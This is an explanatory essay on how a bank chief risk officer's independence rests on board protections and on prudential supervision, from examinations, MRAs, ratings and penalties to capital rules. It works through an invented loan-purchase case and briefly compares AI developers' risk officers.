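# How Bank Risk Officers' Independence Depends on Prudential Supervision, and What AI Developers Would Have to Replace

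## Bank risk officers, bank supervisors and the claim that one depends on the other

Most large banks have a chief risk officer (CRO), an executive who heads the bank's independent risk function and reports on risk to the chief executive and the board of directors. Government supervisors also watch these banks closely, so a CRO who objects to profitable business can seek support from the state as well as the board. How much of the CRO's independence comes from the state is an open question. It also matters for companies that build advanced AI, which employ people to do similar work without a bank supervisor to support them.

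In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a US national bank with $120 billion in assets plans to buy personal loans that a technology company makes through its app. The head of consumer lending expects the business to earn $90 million a year. The CRO objects that the loss estimates come from four years in which few borrowers lost their jobs, that the technology company collects its fee whether or not anyone repays, and that the loans would use up nearly all the room left under the board's limit on unsecured consumer credit. The head of consumer lending answers that two rivals already do this and have lost nothing. The chief executive has both memos and must drop the plan, shrink it, or go ahead despite the CRO's objection, which would be an override.

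The chief executive can override the CRO but can't keep the disagreement private. Under guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, the risk function at a bank of this size should tell the board or the board's risk committee about any significant difference between its assessment of a risk and the chief executive's. Government examiners can also read the CRO's memo.

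### The post and its independence

Much of a CRO's work is routine. The Federal Reserve's rule for large bank holding companies (the companies that own banks), *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (eCFR, 2014), requires the officer to oversee the setting of company-wide risk limits, monitor whether business units keep to them, test the controls, and report weaknesses and emerging risks to the risk committee. The rule gives the officer no veto. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former CRO of Customers Bank, told the trade publication Banking Dive that the industry has moved away from CROs with veto power and now wants CROs who lead by influence. This makes backing more important, because a CRO's influence depends on what others expect to happen if they refuse to listen.

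Banks divide risk work according to the three lines model. The Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors, describes the lines in *Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of its guidelines. The first line is the business units, which take risks and are responsible for them. The second line consists of an independent risk function, run by the CRO, and a compliance function. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two. In the invented case, the head of consumer lending is responsible for the loans, the CRO is responsible for the judgment that they are riskier than they look, and the auditors would later check whether both had followed the bank's procedures.

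The three lines of defense model is widely used, but Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of the financial institutions had adopted it. He also reports the criticism that second-line staff, who include the CRO, often work too closely with the people who earn the profits and come to share their appetite for risk. Two of the critics, Arndorfer and Minto, proposed in 2015 to add a fourth line made up of supervisors and external auditors. Their proposal treats the internal lines as incomplete without an external one, which is close to the claim that risk officers' independence depends on supervision.

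A CRO is independent when they can object, escalate and be heard without depending for pay, budget or job on the people whose risks the CRO judges. Three official texts turn this independence into different sets of arrangements that a bank can put in writing.

| | Basel Committee guidelines | Federal Reserve rule in the eCFR | OCC guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Large, complex and internationally active banks, and others according to risk | Bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets | Banks with $50 billion or more in assets |
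| Reporting line | Directly to the board or its risk committee | To both the risk committee and the chief executive | One level below the chief executive; no business executive oversees the risk unit |
| Access to the board | Unrestricted, with the option to meet without executive directors | Reports to the risk committee at least quarterly | Unrestricted |
| Appointment and dismissal | Board or risk committee approves; the bank discloses a removal publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | None specified | Board or risk committee approves |
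| Pay | Board or risk committee approves | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Board or risk committee approves |
| Budget | Board or risk committee approves | None specified | Risk unit should maintain the staffing its role requires |

The gap in the Federal Reserve's column is serious because its rule doesn't stop a chief executive from dismissing the CRO after a disagreement. The OCC and the Basel Committee both leave that decision to the board, and the Basel Committee also calls for the bank to discuss with its supervisor why the officer left. That discussion is the only protection in the table that requires a supervisor, and a board could adopt all the others on its own. For example, as chair of the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, the risk management consultant James Lam sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or fire the CRO, or change the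 CRO's pay, without the committee's approval, according to Banking Dive.

Written protection has an obvious weakness, however. Somebody has to enforce it when the board itself wants the profits.

### Regulation and supervision

Prudential regulation is the set of general, binding rules meant to keep banks sound, such as minimum capital requirements. Prudential supervision is continuing oversight of individual banks by officials who have access to inside information and discretion over what to demand.

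The Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why banking has both rules and supervisors. Officials can't measure a bank's risk of failure and compare it with a legal limit, as an environmental agency can with what comes out of a chimney. The rules therefore limit things that officials can observe, especially capital, as stand-ins for that risk. But a balance sheet shows very little about how carefully a bank chose its borrowers, and a bank can take on new risk fast, so supervisors go inside, read the files and use their judgment. In the invented case, a capital rule would apply to the personal loans whether the technology company picked its borrowers well or badly. A supervisor could ask the same question as the CRO, which is why the loss estimates cover only four good years.

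Tarullo notes that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, yet banks usually act on it. They know the same agencies can examine them, withhold approvals they need and penalize them. Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so supervisors have a great deal of discretion. A CRO may therefore get strong support from them in one dispute and none in the next.

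In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks. The OCC charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, supervises banks for soundness. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the most significant banks and leaves most day-to-day supervision of the others to national authorities.

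### How the post spread

Some companies had CROs before the law required them. Lam was already one in the 1990s, at companies such as Fidelity Investments and GE Capital Market Services. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) reports that Fifth Third Bancorp, a regional banking group in Cincinnati, has had one since 2003, when few organizations did. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 led regulators to require the role. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led the Federal Reserve to propose a CRO requirement in December 2011 and publish the final rule in March 2014. The OCC began a program of "heightened expectations" for large banks in 2010 and made it into formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). The Basel Committee issued revised international principles in July 2015, which the BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) summarizes. A separate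 section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the risk committees of US holding companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets to review the CRO's reports at least once a quarter.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that a chief risk officer's (CRO's) independence depends on supervision has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the officer's authority collapses without supervisors, because chief executives override objections whenever enough money is at stake and boards let them. In the weak form, supervisors strengthen an authority that also has other sources. Directors may fear a large loss, lenders may ask questions, a contract may protect the officer's job, and a CRO who has been right before may be persuasive.

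The history of the post is some evidence against the strong form, though weaker than it might seem. Companies created CROs before any law required them to, so the post did not originate in legislation. But the title alone does not give a CRO authority, and Fifth Third was a supervised bank in 2003 even though no rule required it to have a CRO. Holmquist's account of the job at Customers Bank fits either form. Holmquist would tell management that a plan did not match the bank's strategy or its risk appetite, and that it was going to have a "regulatory trigger". Management would generally agree. The supervisor's likely reaction was only one of these reasons, and nobody can tell from the anecdote whether the others would have been enough.

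Well-known risk management failures do little to test either form of the claim, because both forms concern what happens when supervision is missing. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012 while it had a CRO, a board risk committee and federal supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank, with $212 billion in assets, had no CRO for much of 2022 and failed in March 2023. It was also supervised, though Tarullo judges that its supervision fell well short. These cases show that supervision does not guarantee an effective risk officer, but neither form of the claim implies that it does.

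Firms that no supervisor has power over are more informative. If the strong form is right, management at these firms should overrule risk officers nearly every time serious profit is at stake, whatever the board has put in writing. A few well-documented cases of such officers repeatedly stopping lucrative business against management's wishes would be enough to refute it. If the weak form is right, the record should be mixed, and officers should prevail more often where the board controls their pay and dismissal and has its own reasons to worry about losses.

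Changes in supervision over time are harder to interpret, because both forms of the claim predict that CROs lose influence when supervisors pull back. The forms differ on how much influence CROs lose and which CROs lose the most. If officers with board-approved pay and protection from dismissal lost as much influence as officers with neither, that would favor the strong form, because it would suggest that the internal protections had worked only with a supervisor's backing. If the protected officers kept most of their influence, that would favor the weak form.

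Counting overrides is a poor way to measure a chief risk officer's independence. A bank with no overrides may have an officer who convinces everybody early, or one who gave up objecting years ago. What happened to a plan after the officer objected is more informative, as is whether the officer still had the same job, pay and budget a year later.

Recent changes in the United States are something like a test of whether risk officers' independence depends on supervision. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The joint rule raises the threshold for formal supervisory criticism and leaves banks more responsible for managing risk (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). Tarullo also cites press reports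 that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. In the invented case, the CRO could still warn the chief executive that examiners might object to the personal loans, but the warning would carry less weight if the business were too small to count as a material risk at a $120 billion bank.

Another change would affect the CRO's job directly. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion. The guidelines would then ordinarily no longer apply to the invented bank, so the OCC would no longer expect the bank's board to decide on the CRO's removal and pay. The bank's holding company would still need a CRO under the Federal Reserve's rule. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to November 13, contains no final version of the proposal. It is too early to know whether CROs are losing arguments they would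 have won two years ago. The two forms of the claim lead to different forecasts for banks whose boards keep the old protections voluntarily.

### Why compare banks with AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds that trigger specific tests and safeguards. Someone at the company has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and has to be willing to contest a release that would earn a lot of money. That person is an AI risk officer, whatever their title, and their position resembles the CRO's in the invented case.

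Schuett drew up a sample organization chart for an AI company, with a CRO in the second line and a risk committee on the board. In a 2023 article, Schuett found no public sign that large technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the three lines model, and warned that lessons from other industries may not carry over, since AI companies are built around research and a general-purpose technology poses broader risks than most products. Another difficulty is that banks developed the CRO post while supervisors were already examining them. If the strong form of the claim is true, an AI developer that copies the CRO's job description without replacing the supervisor will reproduce little of the officer's independence. If only the weak form is true, a good part of that independence can come from the board and from contracts, and the developer can start writing those contracts now.

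## Following a risk officer's objection through examination, approval and penalty

Suppose the chief executive of the $120 billion bank sides with the head of consumer lending and buys the loans over the CRO's objection. The board's risk committee hears both executives and lets the decision stand. That settles the matter inside the bank, so any further support for the CRO has to come from the OCC. The OCC can examine the decision, consider it when the bank next seeks approval for something, and in serious cases impose a penalty.

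Suppose, to add more invented figures, that the bank buys $3 billion of loans. The head of consumer lending expects to lose 4% over the life of the loans, while the CRO thinks a recession could push the loss to 12%, which is $240 million more. The bank earns about $1.2 billion in an ordinary year and has $12 billion in capital. The CRO had offered to accept a smaller purchase earning $50 million a year instead of $90 million, so overriding the CRO earns the bank an extra $40 million a year if the business performs as its sponsor expects.

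### Examination

Examiners are agency employees. Each larger bank has a dedicated team that monitors it continuously, and Tarullo describes frequent contact between these teams and the bank's officials. Small banks see examiners much less often. A new interagency rule lets nearly 200 more banks move from a 12-month to an 18-month cycle of on-site examinations, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. A CRO at one of those banks could wait 18 months for an examiner to read the file.

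Federal law gives examiners access to all of a national bank's affairs and lets them question its officers under oath, though they seldom need to. An examiner who wants to understand the loan purchase can ask for the risk committee's minutes, the CRO's memo, the contract with the technology company, the loss model and a sample of loan files, and then interview the people responsible for them. Examiners had this access long before Congress gave their agencies general enforcement powers. When the OCC and the FDIC published their new rule on supervision in the Federal Register (2026), they cited instructions from 1951 that already told examiners to write up "matters requiring attention" (MRAs).

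In the invented case, the head of the examination team meets the CRO every month without anyone from the lending business. The CRO doesn't have to bring a complaint, because the examiners have read the minutes and will ask. A CRO who reported every lost argument to the government would soon have no working relationship with the chief executive, but answering an examiner's question is much easier to defend. A federal statute also forbids insured banks from punishing employees who give a banking agency information about possible violations of law or gross mismanagement. The CRO can't count on that protection, because an honest disagreement about loss estimates may be neither.

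Examiners would check the CRO's objection themselves by reworking the loss estimates for a recession and reviewing how the technology company picks borrowers. The memo is useful to them mainly as a guide to where to look in a bank with many thousands of files. If the OCC supervises the two rivals that already buy such loans, its staff can also see how those loans are performing, which the CRO doesn't know. They can't pass on another bank's confidential results, but they can ask better questions.

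Supervisors don't always act on the evidence available to them. When Silicon Valley Bank's own models gave unfavorable results for liquidity and interest rate risk, management changed the models' assumptions instead of the bank's practices. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign, yet the supervisors took no quick or tough action. They had concentrated far more on the bank's process for managing liquidity risk than on how bad its liquidity position had become.

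### Turning a disagreement into a finding

Since November 2, 2026, the new rule has limited what OCC and FDIC examiners may demand. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to banks, explains the grades of criticism.

| Grade | What examiners must establish | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too minor for an MRA | The bank decides whether to act, and the board need not see it |
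| MRA | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or a violation of banking law | The board must see it and the bank must correct the problem |
| Unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm | The agency may issue an order or a fine |

Harm that has already happened, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, is also grounds for an MRA or a finding of an unsafe or unsound practice.

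Before issuing an MRA, the examiners must show that the purchase was imprudent. The head of consumer lending will repeat that two rivals do the same. This is a decent argument because the rule defines prudence by generally accepted standards and doesn't require a bank to follow best practice. But the agencies kept the right to judge a widespread practice imprudent. They also cite buying a loan portfolio as an example of a single decision that can count as an unsafe practice if it meets the other conditions.

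The examiners must then connect the purchase to material harm. A recession during the life of the loans is foreseeable even if it isn't the most likely outcome, and the agencies write in the Federal Register that "reasonably foreseeable" can cover a range of outcomes. For example, they think examiners could have issued an MRA to Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 over its vulnerability to a large rise in interest rates. Whether $240 million is material is harder to say. It is 20% of the invented bank's annual earnings but only 2% of its capital, and the agencies declined to set a numerical threshold. The threshold is lower at riskier and more complex banks, and examiners may assess harm to a particular business line or product. The CRO therefore has a reasonable chance of seeing an MRA. The examiners are much less likely to find an unsafe or unsound practice, because they would have to argue that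 the harm is likely, and a recession is only possible.

This affects how a CRO should write an objection. Examiners now have to give the bank the basis for an MRA, using "objective facts and sound reasoning", and the agencies say speculative concerns shouldn't support one. Examiners can use a CRO's estimate of the loss if unemployment rises by three percentage points, but not a general warning about a credit bubble. The rule may favor CROs whose risks are easy to quantify over those who worry about fraud, weak controls or a business nobody understands yet.

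The examiners would criticize the loss estimates that the chief executive relied on, not the decision to overrule the CRO. A chief executive is entitled to overrule a CRO, and examiners who punished every override would in effect give the CRO a veto. In the invented case, the examiners discuss a draft with management, then tell the board in a letter that the bank approved the purchase using estimates that excluded a recession. They require new estimates and a revised purchase limit within 90 days. The directors who accepted the chief executive's view in private now have to answer the same objection from a government agency.

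Bank staff then report progress and examiners check it. Examiners have often kept an MRA open after the bank fixed the problem, to see whether the fix would last. The agencies now think this distracts boards. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement Activities* (2026) reports that the OCC has also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time. This should help a CRO predict which objections examiners will take up.

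An MRA is still weaker than an order. The bank must correct the problem, but failing to do so isn't automatically an unsafe or unsound practice, and the bank can appeal. Supervisory findings are confidential, so shareholders and journalists will not learn about this one. The pressure on the chief executive comes from directors and from the possibility that the finding could lower the bank's rating.

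Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's holding company, did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. A CRO who fails to interest the OCC is therefore unlikely to find the Federal Reserve much more receptive.

### Ratings and permissions

Supervisors generally rate a bank once a year after an examination. The US system for banks, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5. The loan purchase could affect the scores for asset quality and management. One MRA probably wouldn't move a healthy bank's overall score from 2 to 3, but several unresolved ones might, particularly if examiners concluded that the chief executive habitually ignored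 the risk function.

Tarullo explains that a bank can share an owner with an investment bank only if it is "well managed", which Congress defined as an overall score of 1 or 2. Low ratings also bring higher deposit insurance premiums, demands for improvement plans and, in some cases, formal action. For the largest holding companies, which have a separate rating system, the Federal Reserve loosened the standard in November 2025, so a company can now count as well managed despite deficient governance and controls.

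Supervisors have further leverage when a bank wants to expand. US banks need approval for activities ranging from opening branches to merging with another bank, and an agency can withhold approval of a merger over doubts about "managerial resources". Speed matters in a merger because the other bank's shareholders won't wait indefinitely. Tarullo observes that banks may address supervisors' concerns considerably more diligently around the time of an application than after a reprimand at other times.

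If the invented bank hopes to buy a $15 billion competitor next spring, the CRO's objection becomes much more persuasive, because the chief executive may want the MRA closed before applying for approval, even if that means halving the loan purchases. The same objection, on the same evidence, would carry less weight if the bank had no plans to expand. The strength of supervisory backing therefore depends partly on whether the bank wants to expand, which has nothing to do with whether the CRO is right.

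Some supervisors also have a say in who becomes CRO. In the United States, this power applies mostly to weak banks. A healthy bank can choose its CRO without approval, but a low rating can oblige a bank to seek approval for changes in its senior management.

British and European supervisors get involved earlier. In the United Kingdom, a bank can't appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) until the Prudential Regulation Authority has approved them. The director who chairs the risk committee also needs approval and is specifically responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. In the euro area, the European Central Bank assesses everyone who joins the management board of a significant bank, including a CRO who sits on it. A 2024 EU directive extends supervisors' assessments to heads of risk without a board seat at large banks. EU law also prevents a bank from removing its head of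 risk unless the board, in its supervisory role, approves first.

Supervisory approval of appointments mainly stops a chief executive from choosing a CRO who is unqualified or too compliant. It does less for a good CRO who loses an argument two years later, though it gives the chief executive a reason to hesitate before forcing that CRO out, because the same officials will have to approve the successor and will probably ask what went wrong. US supervisors have this power only when a bank is already in trouble. Approval power also doesn't make a bank fill the post promptly, as Silicon Valley Bank's long vacancy illustrates.

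### From closing banks to fining people

For a century, American bank supervisors had severe penalties available but few moderate ones. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, the OCC could put a national bank into receivership if the bank broke the requirements Congress had set. An examiner could demand that a bank change imprudent but legal behavior, but if the bank refused, the OCC had a legal response only if the bank had also broken the statute and the Comptroller was willing to close it. Closing a bank could deprive local businesses of credit, so the OCC often held back even after clear violations. The FDIC later had a similar problem, because its original remedy for persistent unsafe practices was to end a bank's deposit insurance, which would soon amount to closing the bank.

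Tarullo describes how Congress added intermediate sanctions in two steps. In 1966 it let the agencies issue cease-and-desist orders against unsafe or unsound practices and remove bank officials for certain violations and unsafe acts. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added civil fines. A supervisor could now respond to a bad lending decision by ordering the bank to stop that kind of lending, and such an order harms almost nobody outside the bank.

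A threat works only if the person hearing it thinks the other side might carry it out. The chief executive of the invented bank can safely assume that the OCC will not close a $120 billion bank over $3 billion of personal loans, but an order freezing the loan program is plausible. The milder penalty therefore has more influence on the decision, even though closure would be far worse for the bank.

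The legal test for using these powers against banks has become harder to meet. During the 1966 hearings, John Horne, who chaired the board supervising savings and loan associations, described an unsafe practice as an imprudent one whose "possible consequences" would include abnormal risk or loss. Under the 2026 rule, material harm must be likely. But the agencies left individuals out of the new definition and will judge them by the older standards. They reasoned that one person's misconduct seldom threatens a large bank's finances, and that an offender who escaped penalty for that reason could move to a smaller bank and repeat it.

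An executive can therefore face action over conduct that would not count as unsafe or unsound for the bank itself. But the agency must show more than poor judgment. One tier of fines applies to people who recklessly engage in an unsafe practice and meet a further condition, such as causing more than a minimal loss. A higher tier covers knowing misconduct that causes a substantial loss or brings a substantial gain. A chief executive who read the CRO's memo, asked for a second estimate and gave reasons for going ahead would face little risk of a penalty.

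The memo matters when an executive has been less careful. An executive who received a written warning can't later claim that nobody saw the problem, so the memo is useful evidence of recklessness or knowledge. Enforcement therefore gives executives a personal reason to read and answer objections, even when the chance of a fine is small, which is probably one of the more valuable things it does for a CRO.

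Regulators still fine banks, but the most prominent recent fine did not concern judgments about credit. Comptroller Jonathan Gould told Congress on December 1, 2026 that the OCC had recently issued the largest civil penalty in its history, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). He mentioned the penalty while warning banks about money laundering controls. He also asked Congress to clarify the agency's authority to seek such penalties in federal district court, since uncertainty about that authority gives a bank's lawyers leverage in negotiations.

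### If the chief executive tries to fire the CRO

Suppose the chief executive, annoyed by the memo and the MRA, wants to replace the CRO. The OCC guidelines on heightened standards leave that decision to the board or its risk committee, which "approves all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of the CRO. The risk unit should also tell the board about significant disagreements with the chief executive and significant instances where the chief executive fails to hold business units to the bank's risk framework. Reporting on the chief executive would otherwise look disloyal, but the guidelines make it an official duty, which the CRO would breach by keeping quiet.

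These are guidelines, and most of their sentences use "should". They have legal force because of the procedure in the OCC's *Safety and Soundness Standards*, known as part 30. If the chief executive dismissed the CRO without the risk committee's approval, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The OCC determines, from an examination or any other information, that the bank has failed to meet the standard. It may then request a compliance plan.
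2. The bank normally has 30 days to submit a plan with the steps it will take and a timetable. The OCC has 30 days to approve the plan or ask for more information.
3. If the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan, or fails in any material respect to carry one out, the OCC must order it to correct the deficiency. The bank usually gets notice and up to 14 days to respond, but the OCC can issue an order that takes effect immediately.
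4. If the bank disobeys the order, the OCC can ask a federal court to enforce it. It can also fine the bank and any individual who took part in the violation.

The order in the third step is mandatory, but the OCC can choose whether to start the procedure by requesting a plan. The new rule also limits when examiners can issue an MRA instead. The agencies write in the Federal Register that failing to follow guidelines isn't a violation of banking law, so it can't support an MRA on that ground. Their example is a different set of guidelines in part 30, but the same reasoning should apply to the heightened standards. To issue an MRA over the dismissal, examiners would have to connect it to material financial harm.

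The procedure is also slow for a dismissed CRO. If the bank submits a bad plan, the OCC could take more than two months to issue an ordinary order even without delays, and the CRO will be looking for work by then. Part 30 does not guarantee reinstatement, and a bank might satisfy the OCC by adopting a better dismissal procedure for the next CRO.

The larger gap is that these provisions protect the CRO from the chief executive but not from the board. If the risk committee approves the dismissal, the bank has followed the guidelines, even if the committee's real reason was that the CRO kept opposing profitable business. Examiners could still ask questions and lower the management score, but only under their general discretion. Under the OCC's proposed $700 billion threshold, the invented bank's CRO would ordinarily lose even the protection from the chief executive.

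### When an override costs more than it earns

All these powers influence a chief executive mainly through expectations. A simple calculation helps to show how strong that influence is. An override is deterred when

*chance of detection × cost if detected > gain from the override*

"Detection" here means that supervisors discover the override, object to it and make the bank pay for it. If the chance of detection is 60% and the cost to the bank is $200 million, the expected cost is $120 million, three times the $40 million the bank gains in a year. A chief executive who believed these numbers would accept the CRO's smaller purchase. The numbers are illustrative, and the table varies them.

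| Case | Chance | Cost | Expected cost | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | $200 million | $120 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Supervisors seldom act | 15% | $200 million | $30 million | $40 million | No |
| The penalty is mild | 60% | $50 million | $30 million | $40 million | No |
| Four years pass before supervisors act | 60% | $200 million | $120 million | $160 million | No |
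| Chance and cost both halve | 30% | $100 million | $30 million | $40 million | No |
| Closure is the only penalty | 0.1% | $12 billion | $12 million | $40 million | No |

If only one figure changed, deterrence would last until the chance fell to 20%, the cost fell to about $67 million, or the gain rose to $120 million. Halving either the chance or the cost would not end deterrence, but halving both would, because the expected cost would fall by three quarters. Deterrence also ends if the bank keeps its profits for three years before anyone objects, because the gain then equals the expected cost. The last row shows the old problem with closure, that losing the bank's entire $12 billion of capital doesn't deter an override if nobody believes it will happen.

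The 60% also combines three probabilities. The chance that examiners at a bank this size see the memo is about 100%. If there is a 75% chance that they issue a finding and an 80% chance that a finding costs the bank serious money, the overall chance is 60%. If a stricter standard for findings cut the 75% to 25%, the overall chance would fall to 20%, and the override would break even. Examiners would still read every document, so a CRO's backing can weaken a great deal without any visible change in the examination.

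The $200 million is the least certain figure, and fines alone would not reach it. The statute sets a maximum of $25,000 a day for reckless unsafe practices, before adjustments for inflation. A full year at that rate is about $9 million, less than a quarter of the annual gain. The maximum for knowing misconduct is higher, but few overrides would meet its conditions. Most of the cost would have to come from lost business, such as a delayed merger or a limit on growth.

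In February 2018, after widespread abuses of customers at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. It lifted the limit in June 2025. If Wells Fargo earned 1% a year on its assets, each percentage point of growth it gave up would have cost about $195 million a year. The invented bank is much smaller, so at the same rate of return, giving up growth equal to 10% of its assets would take about 20 months to cost it $200 million. Supervisors don't impose that sort of restriction over one disputed loan purchase, so 60% is a generous estimate unless a merger is pending or the bank already has a record of ignoring its CRO.

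The calculation treats the bank as one person, but shareholders would bear most of the $200 million, while the chief executive might collect a bonus on the $40 million and retire before supervisors issue the MRA. Supervisors can fine or remove individuals to address this problem, but only for serious misconduct. The calculation also accepts management's estimate of the gain. If the CRO is right about the loans, the bank may lose money instead, and a chief executive who could be convinced of this would need no penalty. Supervisory penalties matter most when management sincerely disagrees with the CRO, or when someone other than the bank's owners would absorb the losses.

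### Compliance work and withheld information

One objection is that supervisory backing changes the job it is meant to protect. A CRO whose influence comes from examiners will spend time on whatever examiners ask about. In the comments on the 2026 rule, one supporter complained that a high percentage of findings concern nonfinancial risks and that bank employees spend more and more time complying with examiners' demands. Banks have an interest in saying so, but Tarullo, who does not want supervision weakened, makes a related point. When agency leaders try to direct examiners through standard procedures, they can discourage the judgment that makes examiners useful and burden banks with unnecessary demands. The attention to process at Silicon Valley Bank fits that description. A CRO there could have satisfied many of the supervisors' requests without addressing the bank's dangerous bond holdings.

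The complaint is also about what kind of official an examiner should be. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted supervisors to act like police officers on the beat, while William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, compared them to fire wardens. The financial regulation scholar Peter Conti-Brown, who recalled this dispute at an event transcribed in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), thinks the system has room for both. The historian Sean Vanatta added that the Federal Reserve's 1954 account of supervision included giving advice, particularly to small banks, while its 2021 account was mostly about compliance. He warned that such descriptions may not match what supervisors do in private.

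If examiners are mainly interested in violations, a CRO's strongest argument is that a plan breaks a rule, and over time the risk function will hire people who are good at finding rules. A CRO can get support for an argument about recessions if examiners are interested in how the bank could lose money. The new rule directs examiners to concentrate on financial harm, which should reduce paperwork. But it also moves lesser weaknesses into supervisory observations that a bank may ignore, so a CRO who is worried about an early problem gets advice but very little backing from examiners.

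A CRO can also rely too much on the argument that supervisors will object, which is quick and avoids a debate about whether the plan is good. But colleagues then learn to judge risk by what the OCC will tolerate, and when the OCC tolerates more, the CRO has no other argument to make. It is better to argue from the expected losses first and mention the examiners afterward.

Withheld information is a more serious worry than paperwork. The head of consumer lending knows that examiners can read whatever the CRO writes down, and so may telephone instead of emailing, share the loss model late, or describe a new business as a small extension of an old one. The CRO then never gets the chance to object. Harsher penalties can make this worse. If doubling the cost of being caught to $400 million made managers so secretive that the chance of detection fell from 60% to 8%, the expected cost would drop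 from $120 million to $32 million, and overriding the CRO would be profitable.

Managers would have reasons to hide things from a CRO even without a supervisor, because the CRO can go to the board, which decides on their budgets and careers. Any independent risk function has this problem, but supervision raises the stakes. It also gives some protection against concealment, because examiners can check the CRO's information against loan files and interviews, and corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime. Managers will conceal weak loan data if examiners treat those who disclose it the same as those who hide it. The agency should therefore set penalties so that a manager who discloses the data and loses the argument risks, at worst, a smaller business and a smaller bonus, while one who conceals it risks their career.

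## What capital rules and deposit insurance add to a bank risk officer's position

Shareholders would absorb the first losses on the personal loans. If a bank loses more than its shareholders have put in, the rest of the loss falls on depositors and other creditors, or on whoever guarantees the deposits. In the United States, the FDIC guarantees deposits up to a legal limit. The government therefore has money at stake in a bank's decisions, and it uses capital rules and insurance premiums to make shareholders pay for more of the risk. Both can help a CRO, though in the invented case they help less than you might expect.

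### Why the state has money at stake

Deposit insurance discourages panics, but it also removes a check on banks. Uninsured depositors who think their bank is taking big risks will move their money or want more interest. Insured depositors have little reason to do either. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for part of the loss. Tarullo describes two other sources of moral hazard in banking. Banks can borrow from the Federal Reserve when they run short of cash, and people may expect the government to rescue a very large bank.

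Suppose a small bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $95 million of insured deposits and $5 million of its owners' money. A manager proposes a business with an even chance of gaining $15 million or losing $25 million. The CRO correctly objects that it would lose $5 million on average, but the owners can't lose more than they have put in. The table compares their position with that of owners who have put in $25 million.

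| Result, in millions | Owners put in $5 million | Owners put in $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, if the business succeeds | +$15 | +$15 |
| Owners, if it fails | −$5 | −$25 |
| Insurer, if it fails | −$20 | $0 |
| Owners' average result | +$5 | −$5 |
| Insurer's average result | −$10 | $0 |

A board that cares only about shareholders has a reason to override the CRO at the first bank and to agree with the CRO at the second. The owners break even when they have $15 million at stake, so a capital requirement above that level would lead the board to agree with the CRO even if no examiner reviewed the plan.

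The owners of the $120 billion bank, by contrast, have $12 billion at stake, so the FDIC would lose nothing even if the personal loans lost the $360 million that the CRO estimates for a recession. The CRO and the shareholders want the same thing and disagree about whose loss estimate is right. Moral hazard is worst at banks already close to failure, because their owners have little left to lose. Tarullo notes that such banks may take excessive risks in the hope of recovering, which economists call gambling for resurrection. A CRO at one of these banks needs outside support far more than a CRO at a healthy bank does.

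The insurer's losses are only part of the damage when a bank fails. The bank may be unable to repay other banks, and it may have to sell assets so fast that prices fall for every bank that owns similar ones. Investors may also withdraw from banks that resemble it, as they did from Signature Bank and First Republic after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. If many banks weaken together, sound businesses can't borrow and a recession gets worse. Shareholders don't pay these costs, so they would accept too much risk even without deposit insurance. Regulators still don't try to eliminate the risk. Tarullo points out that a risk-free bank could hold only entirely safe assets, such as US Treasury securities, and would make no loans.

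### Capital as a common unit

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, who can't demand it back as depositors can. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for assets they consider riskier. The basic calculation is

*loans × risk weight × capital requirement = owners' money tied up*

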